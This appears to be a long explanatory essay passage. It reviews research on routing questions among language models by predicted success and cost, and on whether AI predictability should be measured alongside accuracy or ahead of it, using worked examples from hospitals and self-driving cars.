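*RouterBench*, a benchmark released in 2024, contains 405,467 stored responses from 11 models to questions from eight datasets, each with a quality score and a cost in dollars, according to *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026). Researchers can replay a router's choices on these records without running any model, which makes routers much cheaper to compare. *RouterBench* (2024) describes the benchmark as a standard way to measure both the cost and the performance of routers.

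*RouterBench* also popularised a demanding baseline that makes no predictions. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and costs $1 per thousand questions, while another is right 80% of the time and costs $5. Choosing between them by coin toss for each question gives 70% accuracy for $3. Changing the proportions gives any point on the straight line between the two models on a plot of accuracy against cost, and a router is useful only if it beats this line. Wang, White and colleagues (2026) note in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* that none of the learned routers in *RouterBench* beat it.

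### Reading one model to predict others

In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) ran open models on each question and trained a small network on those models' activations to predict which candidate models would succeed. This avoids putting a probe on every candidate, which would be impractical for a router because each candidate would have to process every question.

They tested this on three pools of models. The perfect router in the table picks a model that answers correctly whenever the pool has one, like the virtual best solver for SAT.

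| Pool | Best single model | Router's gain | Perfect router | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 large models | 65.4% | 10.9 points | 89.3% | 45.6% |
| 20 small models | 71.2% | 4.2 points | 92.0% | 20.4% |
| 9 models of mixed size | 82.2% | 1.2 points | 89.4% | 17.3% |

On the large models, the router that used activations gained 10.9 points. The best router that used only the text of the questions gained 8.3, so activations helped. A simple nearest-neighbour router gained 5.8, so a good part of the 10.9 was available just from finding similar questions. In the mixed pool, all nine models were right on more than half of the questions, so there was less to gain, and the best text-based router was only 0.1 points behind the one that used activations.

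Varshney and colleagues also report that the router saved 74.3% in costs on the large models, compared with the most expensive model in the pool. A sensible buyer would not necessarily be using that model.

The router worked well on the humanities and social sciences after training on science and engineering questions, with accuracy 0.7 points lower than when it was trained on all subjects. When Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, was left out of the training data and used as the test, accuracy fell by 11.4 points and the average AUROC was only 0.64.

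### Predicting the cost as well

The rule depends on *c* as well as *p*, and a model that reasons at length can cost far more on one question than on another. If the large model's answer to the hard question cost $0.06 instead of $0.02, its value would be zero and the small model would be the better choice.

In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) predicted the success and cost of five candidates from the activations of one four-billion-parameter model, the scout, which reads the question but writes nothing. For each candidate, one linear probe on the scout's activations predicts success and another predicts output length, which they convert to a cost at the candidate's prices. The candidates were two open OpenAI models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

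They compared this router with one that used the same predictions of success but assumed that each candidate always writes its median number of tokens. The table shows how much less the scout's router spent at the same accuracy, and how much a router would save if it knew every answer's cost in advance.

| Dataset | Saved with known costs | Saved with the scout |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 60.6% | 33.0% |
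| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 58.0% | 23.4% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 51.9% | 31.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.1% | 27.8% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 38.1% | 23.5% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 35.8% | 9.4% |
| APPS (programming) | 34.4% | 16.8% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 29.2% | 14.9% |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 10.0% | 0.4% |

Knowing the costs in advance would save 29% to 61% on eight of the nine datasets, and the scout saved 9% to 33% on the same eight. The method failed on BigCodeBench because that dataset's solutions are all short and similar, so there was little to save. On CodeContests there was plenty to save, but none of the methods tested predicted solution lengths well. The scout saved 9.4% there, with an uncertainty range of 0.4% to 19.8%.

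These savings show the value of predicting cost, since both routers had the same predictions of success. The value of routing as a whole is better judged against a random mix of the candidates. At equal accuracy, the scout's router cost 15% to 47% less than the mix on six datasets and about the same on the other three. A router with the same predictions of success but median lengths instead of predicted ones did not beat the mix on MMLU-Pro or AIME.

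Routing also did not raise the highest accuracy available. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most accurate candidate on five datasets and close to the most accurate on the rest. On seven datasets, the router's most accurate setting was 0.2 to 2.7 points worse than the best single model. A user who could give up five points of accuracy would save 15% to 40% on six datasets, compared with using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for everything. That could be worthwhile for sorting emails but probably not for setting drug doses.

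A user also has to choose *V* before seeing the results. When Milios and Pal set it using separate questions, their router cost at most 3.3% more than with the best choices in hindsight, but it missed its accuracy targets by 2.2 to 5.3 points.

With only 20 training questions, the length probe kept 51% to 81% of its full saving on the five datasets tested. The whole router, when trained on other benchmarks, still worked well on four of seven new ones. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, it cost slightly more than using that benchmark's own median lengths.

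### How much comes from recognising the kind of question

A hospital could also route with a fixed table that sends billing questions to one model and drug questions to another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten routers in *LLMRouterBench*, using results from 33 models on 21 datasets. With a pool of 20 small models, the leading routers were about equally accurate, and their accuracy was close to that of a table that assigns each dataset to its best model. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the gain from routing may come from recognizing a question's subject, such as mathematics or code, rather than from judging individual questions.

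When few models could answer a question, the routers usually failed to pick one of them. On questions that at most three of the 20 small models got right, two of the leading routers picked a model that answered correctly only 25% and 23% of the time.

With 13 stronger models, routing at best raised average accuracy 4% above that of GPT-5, the best single model, or matched GPT-5's accuracy for 31.7% less money. Several routers did worse than GPT-5. FrugalGPT's cascade was among the methods that struggled to save money without losing accuracy.

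Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found the same pattern with 21 methods on five benchmarks. The best five methods were within 0.22 percentage points of each other on average, and a nearest-neighbour router was in the top two for overall accuracy. Even the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the perfect router. Most had learned which models are strong in general but were poor at predicting which model would get a particular question right. Ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and fine-tuning together added only 1.24 points.

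Part of the gap to the perfect router could be due to luck. To check this on one benchmark, Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and took the majority result for each model. About 93% of the gap remained, so most of it reflects consistent differences between the models. But these routers used embeddings of the question, and the results with activations from much larger models suggest that a better representation of the question can close some of the gap.

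*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) describes a small pilot that tried to measure how much a fixed routing table can achieve. Fourteen models answered 294 questions of seven types, such as mathematics, coding and extracting data from documents, in English, Korean and Hindi. The best single model failed on 29 questions that some other model could answer. Choosing one model for each type of question fixed 21 of these, and choosing by language as well fixed two more, leaving six for a more sophisticated router.

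The pilot probably overstates how well the table works, because Lee chose the models and scored the table on the same 294 questions. Each type of question also came from a single source, so the results may depend on quirks of those seven datasets. Lee also ran every model twice with identical settings and random sampling turned off, and 5.37% of the individual results still changed. A one-point lead for one router over another on a few hundred questions may therefore come from this kind of variation.

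The case for a table is weaker for predicting cost. Milios and Pal pooled their nine datasets and compared the scout with a router that was given each question's dataset and used that dataset's median lengths. Even without this information, the scout cost 22.4% less at equal accuracy. Questions from the same dataset can need answers of very different lengths, and much of this variation is predictable.

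### Routers already in use

OpenAI's GPT-5 and Hugging Face's HuggingChat Omni include routing, according to Li and colleagues, and several companies sell it as a service. Li and colleagues tested one such service, OpenRouter's automatic router, and found that its accuracy was 24.7% lower than GPT-5's. OpenRouter chose from its own pool of models, so the lower accuracy may be due to the pool as much as to the predictions.

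Wang and colleagues ran a broader test of six commercial routers in 14 settings, with 800 questions on subjects including coding, mathematics, office work and tool use. They compared each router with a random mix of two models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at the same cost.

| Router | Settings tested | Accuracy compared with the random mix |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | 1 | −1.0 points |
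| Nadir | 2 | −1.4 to −1.8 |
| Microsoft Azure | 2 | −2.2 to −8.4 |
| OpenRouter | 6 | −2.0 to −8.8 |
| Not Diamond | 2 | −4.1 to −8.8 |
| Orca | 1 | −10.5 |

None of the routers beat the random mix. The vLLM router came closest, within the margin of error, but it was the only one fitted to the researchers' own training data. The routers' choices were at most weakly related to how hard a question was, and most routers sent nearly all the questions from one source to the same model.

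Much of the problem was the choice of models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so a router that sent questions to almost any other model was likely to lose to a random mix of these two. The comparison favours the mix somewhat, because Wang and colleagues picked the pair after seeing the results of 26 models. However, the routers also did not beat the mix when it was limited to models available to them.

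Wang and colleagues at Fastino Labs then built their own router for the same two models. It chose the stronger model more often for harder questions, but its accuracy was no better than the random mix's. When a cheap model is nearly as good as the best one, even excellent predictions add little. The scout's results fit this explanation. Its saving on LiveCodeBench fell from 27.8% to 6.5% without the cheapest candidate, which solved about half of the problems at a small fraction of the others' cost.

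### The hardest questions and the longest answers

Wang and colleagues also object to the decision rule itself, because it tends to give the hardest questions to the cheapest model. In the one-parameter model from item response theory, the gain from using a stronger model is

$$\sigma(\theta_{\text{strong}} - \beta) - \sigma(\theta_{\text{weak}} - \beta),$$

which is largest when the difficulty β is halfway between the two abilities. With abilities of 2 and 0, the models' chances on a question of difficulty 1 are 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. On a question of difficulty 5 they are about 5% and 1%. The strong model is then hardly worth paying for, so the rule picks the weak one. Wang and colleagues think users would want the more capable model to try anyway, and they propose rewarding routers for sending it the hardest questions. They acknowledge that this is a judgement on which readers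 may differ.

At the hospital, neither model should answer a question that both will probably get wrong. The rule already sends such questions to the pharmacist if she is one of the options and wrong answers are penalized. Many router evaluations don't include the option of passing a question to a person. The scout's router, for example, has to answer every question.

The other objection is that a router can score well by saving the strong model for questions with short answers, since every correct answer counts the same but long answers cost more. In one test, Wang and colleagues moved a fifth of the questions from a cheap model to an expensive one. Moving the fifth with the shortest answers cost 1.5% as much as moving the hardest fifth, and accuracy was only 1.6 points lower. They call this "accuracy hacking" and propose charging every answer at its model's average cost.

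A buyer who pays by the token does save this money, and the saving would not show up in average costs. The weakness is that every question gets the same *V*. If reviewing a patient's whole list of medicines is worth 20 times as much as looking up one dose, the hospital can set *V* 20 times as high for the review, and the rule will then allow the higher cost of the longer answer.

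## Whether predictability should be measured as well as accuracy, or ahead of it

Routing and rejection work with the models already available. A hospital could also choose a model partly because its failures are easy to foresee, and a developer could train a model to have this property. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues for both. Few people would dispute its claim that, all else being equal, more predictable systems are preferable. It also makes the much stronger claim that predictability should take priority over performance.

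### The argument

Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate the argument with two self-driving systems. System A always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. System B does better on average, but it fails at random, so the driver never knows when to take over. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider System A safer.

The reasoning has four steps:

1. A failure does harm when somebody relies on the system in that case.
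2. Somebody who foresees a failure can avoid relying on the system, for example by taking the wheel.
3. Nobody can make a general-purpose system succeed on every input, and its average score doesn't show where it will fail.
4. A system that fails more often can therefore do less harm, if people can foresee more of its failures.

Step 2 requires someone who can take over when the system is likely to fail. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 trips, 200 of them at night. System A fails on half of its night trips and never by day, while System B fails on 5% of its trips at any hour. If a careful human drives System A's night trips, System A has no failures, while System B has 50 if it makes all its trips without help. The human could take 200 of System B's trips instead, but without knowing which trips would fail, they would prevent only about ten failures. If nobody can take over, System A has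 100 failures and System B still has 50.

Each takeover also carries a loss. If that loss is *R* and the loss from each failure is *E*, System A with a human driver at night has a total loss of 200*R*, while System B alone has a total loss of 50*E*. System A is the better choice only if a failure is more than four times as bad as a takeover. That is clearly true of hitting a pedestrian, but it may not be true of a spelling mistake that a reader will notice anyway.

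### What counts as predictable

To compare systems, we need a measure. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines one for any outcome that somebody can score, such as success or safety. Let *v* be the outcome when user *u* gives instance *i* to system *s*. Validity prediction means estimating the probability of each possible *v* from *i*, *s* and *u*. The system's unpredictability is then

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, S(\hat{p}(v \mid i, s, u),\, v)\,\big],$$

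where *S* is a measure of error such as the Brier score, and the set *F* contains every predictor allowed under some limit on data, computing or features. In words, it is the average error of the best predictor in the set. If *F* contains only simple formulas with one feature, System A is still fairly predictable, because the time of day is enough.

A system whose behaviour is easy to predict can have failures that are hard to predict. If a classifier labels every photograph "cat", its answer is always known, but predicting when it will be right requires working out which photographs show cats, which is the task it was meant to do. Success can also be predictable when the output is original. A company that asks for an original marketing speech doesn't want to know the wording in advance, but it would like to know whether the speech will follow the outline and avoid offending anyone.

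The definition also leads to a "validity envelope", the largest subset of inputs on which average success is at least ω and the predictor's error is at most σ. With strict limits, System A's envelope is roughly the daytime trips.

### How well people foresaw the failures of older models

Assessors would be less necessary if people could already tell where a model would fail. Three well-known studies suggest people could not, but all the models in those studies date from 2023 or earlier.

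In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, Carlini (2023) asked website visitors how likely GPT-4 was to answer each of a series of questions correctly. The score was the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a player gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.69. A results page from Carlini lists players' average loss on 28 questions. It was worse than 0.69 on 26 of them, and the mean over all 28 was 1.40.

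Pacchiardi and colleagues' claim that people barely beat chance comes from this quiz. It seems to conflict with the players' loss, which was twice what they would have got by always answering 50%. Both can be true, because a player who is right on 60% of the questions but always 95% confident has an average loss of 1.23. The players' main problem was probably overconfidence. The questions may also have been unusually hard to forecast, since Carlini invites readers to send in ones that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses.

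Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Most random pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers used a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would lead to one. BERT predicted whether people would revise with an AUROC of 0.81, so people generalise in fairly regular ways.

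The models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. For example, Llama-2-70B correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending. This made people more confident that it could work out a short sum with small numbers, which it then got wrong.

Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can do worse once people choose where to use it. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees what the second model can do may trust it with all three. If the three subjects are equally common, the second model will be right on 67% of the questions it gets, while the first, used only for arithmetic, will be right on 100%. But the second model also gives twice as many correct answers, so whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm the mistakes do.

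They then scored eight models, using BERT to estimate what people would believe. A model scores higher when people are confident in it where it is right and not confident where it is wrong. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) for a user who needs to be at least 50% confident before relying on a model, but the worst (0.379) for a user who needs to be 99% confident.

The second result is weak evidence that a cautious user would have been better off with a much weaker model than GPT-4. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at that threshold, and each score came from only 500 pairs of questions. The score gives a wrong answer 99 times the weight of a right one, then divides by the total weight. For a model that is wrong 30% of the time, nearly 98% of the weight falls on its wrong answers. The score therefore mainly measures how much people doubt the model on the questions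 it gets wrong, and getting fewer wrong barely raises it.

#### Errors on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's errors are mostly on questions that people find hard, as people might expect. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming cities, answering science questions and transforming information, such as reordering a schedule. For each question, they estimated how likely people thought an average person was to get it wrong. They also tried 15 natural phrasings of each task.

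Success fell as questions got harder for humans, so people have a rough guide to where a model will fail. But in most cases, no difficulty level was low enough to be safe. One exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got even 60% right at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

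This pattern can make an improving model harder to use. Early models failed at simple additions so regularly that nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add numbers with 50 digits or more, so people had reason to trust them with "Add 3913 and 92", but the models sometimes got it wrong.

The older models also often gave no usable answer, while the later ones gave plausible wrong answers instead, and they mostly did not decline more often as questions got harder. In a separate experiment, participants often accepted wrong answers as correct. These findings matter more for verification than for prediction, because they concern what happens after the model has answered. But they mean that users can't count on catching errors afterwards if nobody predicted them.

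The paper's title is also easy to misread. Larger models gave more correct answers, and models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to phrasing, but a larger share of failures looked like answers. Zhou and colleagues note that most of their participants were not experts and that they did not test models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Many people now use models in these ways. They suggest training models so that their errors more closely match human expectations of difficulty.

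### Tests on agents from 2024 to 2026

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes much newer models. It borrows from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four parts: consistency over repeated runs, robustness to small changes, predictability, and safety, meaning limited harm when something goes wrong.

They tested 15 models as agents, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in them. To measure predictability, they asked each agent for its confidence after it had finished a task. This shows whether agents can recognise their failures afterwards, but not whether anyone could have predicted them.

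Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, meaning that their confidence matched their actual success rates more closely. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers may have deliberately trained for calibration, though they can't confirm it. Greater accuracy could also be part of the explanation. If an agent always states 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, its calibration error falls from 30 points to 5, although it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Benchmark errors can also change measured calibration. Agents looked more overconfident when the faulty τ-bench tasks were included, because an agent that is confident in a correct solution appears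 overconfident if the solution is marked wrong.

Their measure of consistency is also useful for anyone building an assessor. If an agent succeeds on task *t* in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency over *T* tasks is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (2p_t - 1)^2,$$

which is 1 if every task always has the same result and 0 if every task is a coin toss. Expanding the square gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t) = \frac{1-C}{4}.$$

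The left side is the lowest Brier score that any forecast made before the run can reach. With a consistency of 0.6, no assessor can score below 0.10. Rabanser and colleagues found only modest consistency even in the newest models, so some of these agents' failures would be impossible to predict. They ran each task only five times, which tends to make agents look more consistent than they are, so the lowest reachable score is probably somewhat higher than the formula gives.

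### Systems that always fail and systems that seldom do

A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, because a forecast of certain failure is right every time. Its unpredictability in the formula above is zero. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges this and recommends looking for the best balance between predictability and average success. PredictaBoard scores the model and its assessor together for the same reason.

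This answers the objection, but it also limits the claim that predictability should come first. If it always did, the useless system would rank highest. A developer could also make a model more predictable by having it fail every hard question that it now gets right half the time, and few users would want that. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives an example from a competition between agents on simulated navigation tasks. Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable, and the researchers suggest that Juohmaru could look better on a plot of both qualities. The plot would show only that neither agent is better at both, so somebody would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for predictability.

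A very accurate system creates the opposite problem. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time and its assessor predicts a 97% chance of success on every question. The Brier score is 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.029, although the assessor hasn't identified any of the errors in advance. Now suppose another model is right on 95% of the easy half of its questions and 5% of the hard half, and its assessor assigns a 95% chance of success to each easy question and 5% to each hard one. The Brier score is 0.0475, which is worse, although this assessor predicts nearly all of the failures.

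The same objection applies to Rabanser and colleagues' overall predictability score, which is 1 minus the Brier score. An agent that always states its true average success rate would score 0.76 if it succeeded 60% of the time and 0.91 if it succeeded 90% of the time. The score therefore depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be independent of it. Their separate figures for calibration and discrimination are more informative.

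One reply is to correct for the base rate, as Winkler's score does, so that a constant forecast scores zero. Another is to measure the share of answers a user could accept at a given error rate. The table compares the 97% model with a 90% model that has either a good or a mediocre assessor. Like the earlier table of accepted shares, it assumes that the assessors' scores follow two bell curves.

| Model and assessor | Accepted if 5% errors are tolerable | Accepted if 1% is tolerable |
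|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate, constant forecast | 100% | 0% |
| 90% accurate, AUROC of 0.9 | 90% | 52% |
| 90% accurate, AUROC of 0.7 | 50% | less than 1% |

A user who can tolerate 5% errors can use the 97% model without an assessor, even though its failures are unpredictable. A user who can tolerate only 1% can't rely on that model alone, and would do better with the less accurate model if its assessor is good.

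### Predictable to whom

The definition of unpredictability depends on which predictors are in the set *F*, so two people using different sets can disagree about whether the same model is predictable and both be right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes stating the set openly. If the set includes every possible predictor, any deterministic system is perfectly predictable in principle, but that doesn't help anyone who has to make the prediction.

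Because the measure takes the best predictor in the set, a model can become more predictable without changing if somebody builds a better assessor. One good assessor is also enough to show that a model is predictable, while poor results from several assessors don't show that it is unpredictable, since a better assessor might still predict it well.

The choice of predictor also matters for legal liability, where the researchers propose asking whether any available and diligent method could have predicted the harm. A hospital might fail that test because a good assessor existed and it didn't use one. But a nurse can't use an assessor that nobody has installed, so the only predictors available to her are her own judgement and whatever the software shows her.

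### The costs of rejection and of trust

Every rejected question leaves work for someone else, and the model would have answered some of those questions correctly. In the data-wrangling study, rejection lost few correct answers, but getting a lower error rate would have meant rejecting more questions and losing more correct answers.

These drawbacks don't refute the argument, but the comparison has to include them, as with the two self-driving systems. They also depend on how many questions the fallback can handle. If a cautious assessor sends a pharmacist 200 questions a day and she can check only 50, the other 150 will go unanswered or unchecked.

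People may also trust an assessor too much. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that users could mistake a safer system for a safe one. They argue that designers can allow for this, users can learn about it, and the benefits outweigh the risk. They offer no measurements for the last claim, and simple arithmetic shows that it need not hold.

Suppose a nurse asks a model 1,000 questions and it gets 300 wrong. She checks every answer and catches 80% of the errors, so 60 get through. The hospital then installs an assessor that accepts 700 answers, of which 70 are wrong, and she looks up the other 300 questions herself. If she checks the accepted answers as carefully as before, only 14 errors get through. If she stops checking them because the assessor accepted them, all 70 get through, which is slightly worse for her patients than having no assessor. But she saves a lot of time, which may be what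 the hospital wanted.

An assessor that predicts which inputs will make a model behave dangerously could also help an attacker find them. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the net effect to be positive, because safety researchers could use the same predictions to fix the weaknesses before release.

### Reporting predictability and preferring it

There is a strong case for reporting predictability alongside accuracy, because a buyer can't tell from average accuracy how many of a model's failures someone could foresee. In response to the possible objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, Rabanser and colleagues argue that this is true only when accuracy is close to perfect. Current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

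A useful report would name the assessor, describe its training data, and give the share of questions on which a user could accept the model's answer at several error rates. It would also show how well the assessor works on kinds of question absent from its training data. If developers published their models' results on individual questions, other people could produce such a report for them.

Preferring the more predictable model, even when it is less accurate, makes sense under narrower conditions. A failure has to be much worse than using the fallback, the fallback has to be available, and the forecasts have to be good enough to achieve the error rate the user needs. How much the user supervises the system matters too. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.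 A programmer who reads every line of an agent's code can tolerate failures that nobody predicted, but an agent that issues refunds without review needs a safeguard that stops it before it makes a mistake.

The driving example meets these conditions easily, because anyone can tell when it is night and a licensed driver is in the car. Language models seldom fail under conditions that are so easy to recognize. With an assessor no better than PredictaBoard's baselines, the less accurate model in the table would be almost useless to someone who can accept an error rate of at most 1%. A hospital choosing between two models should therefore test each model together with its assessor on questions from the hospital's own wards. If it can't do that, it has little reason to give up accuracy for predictability.
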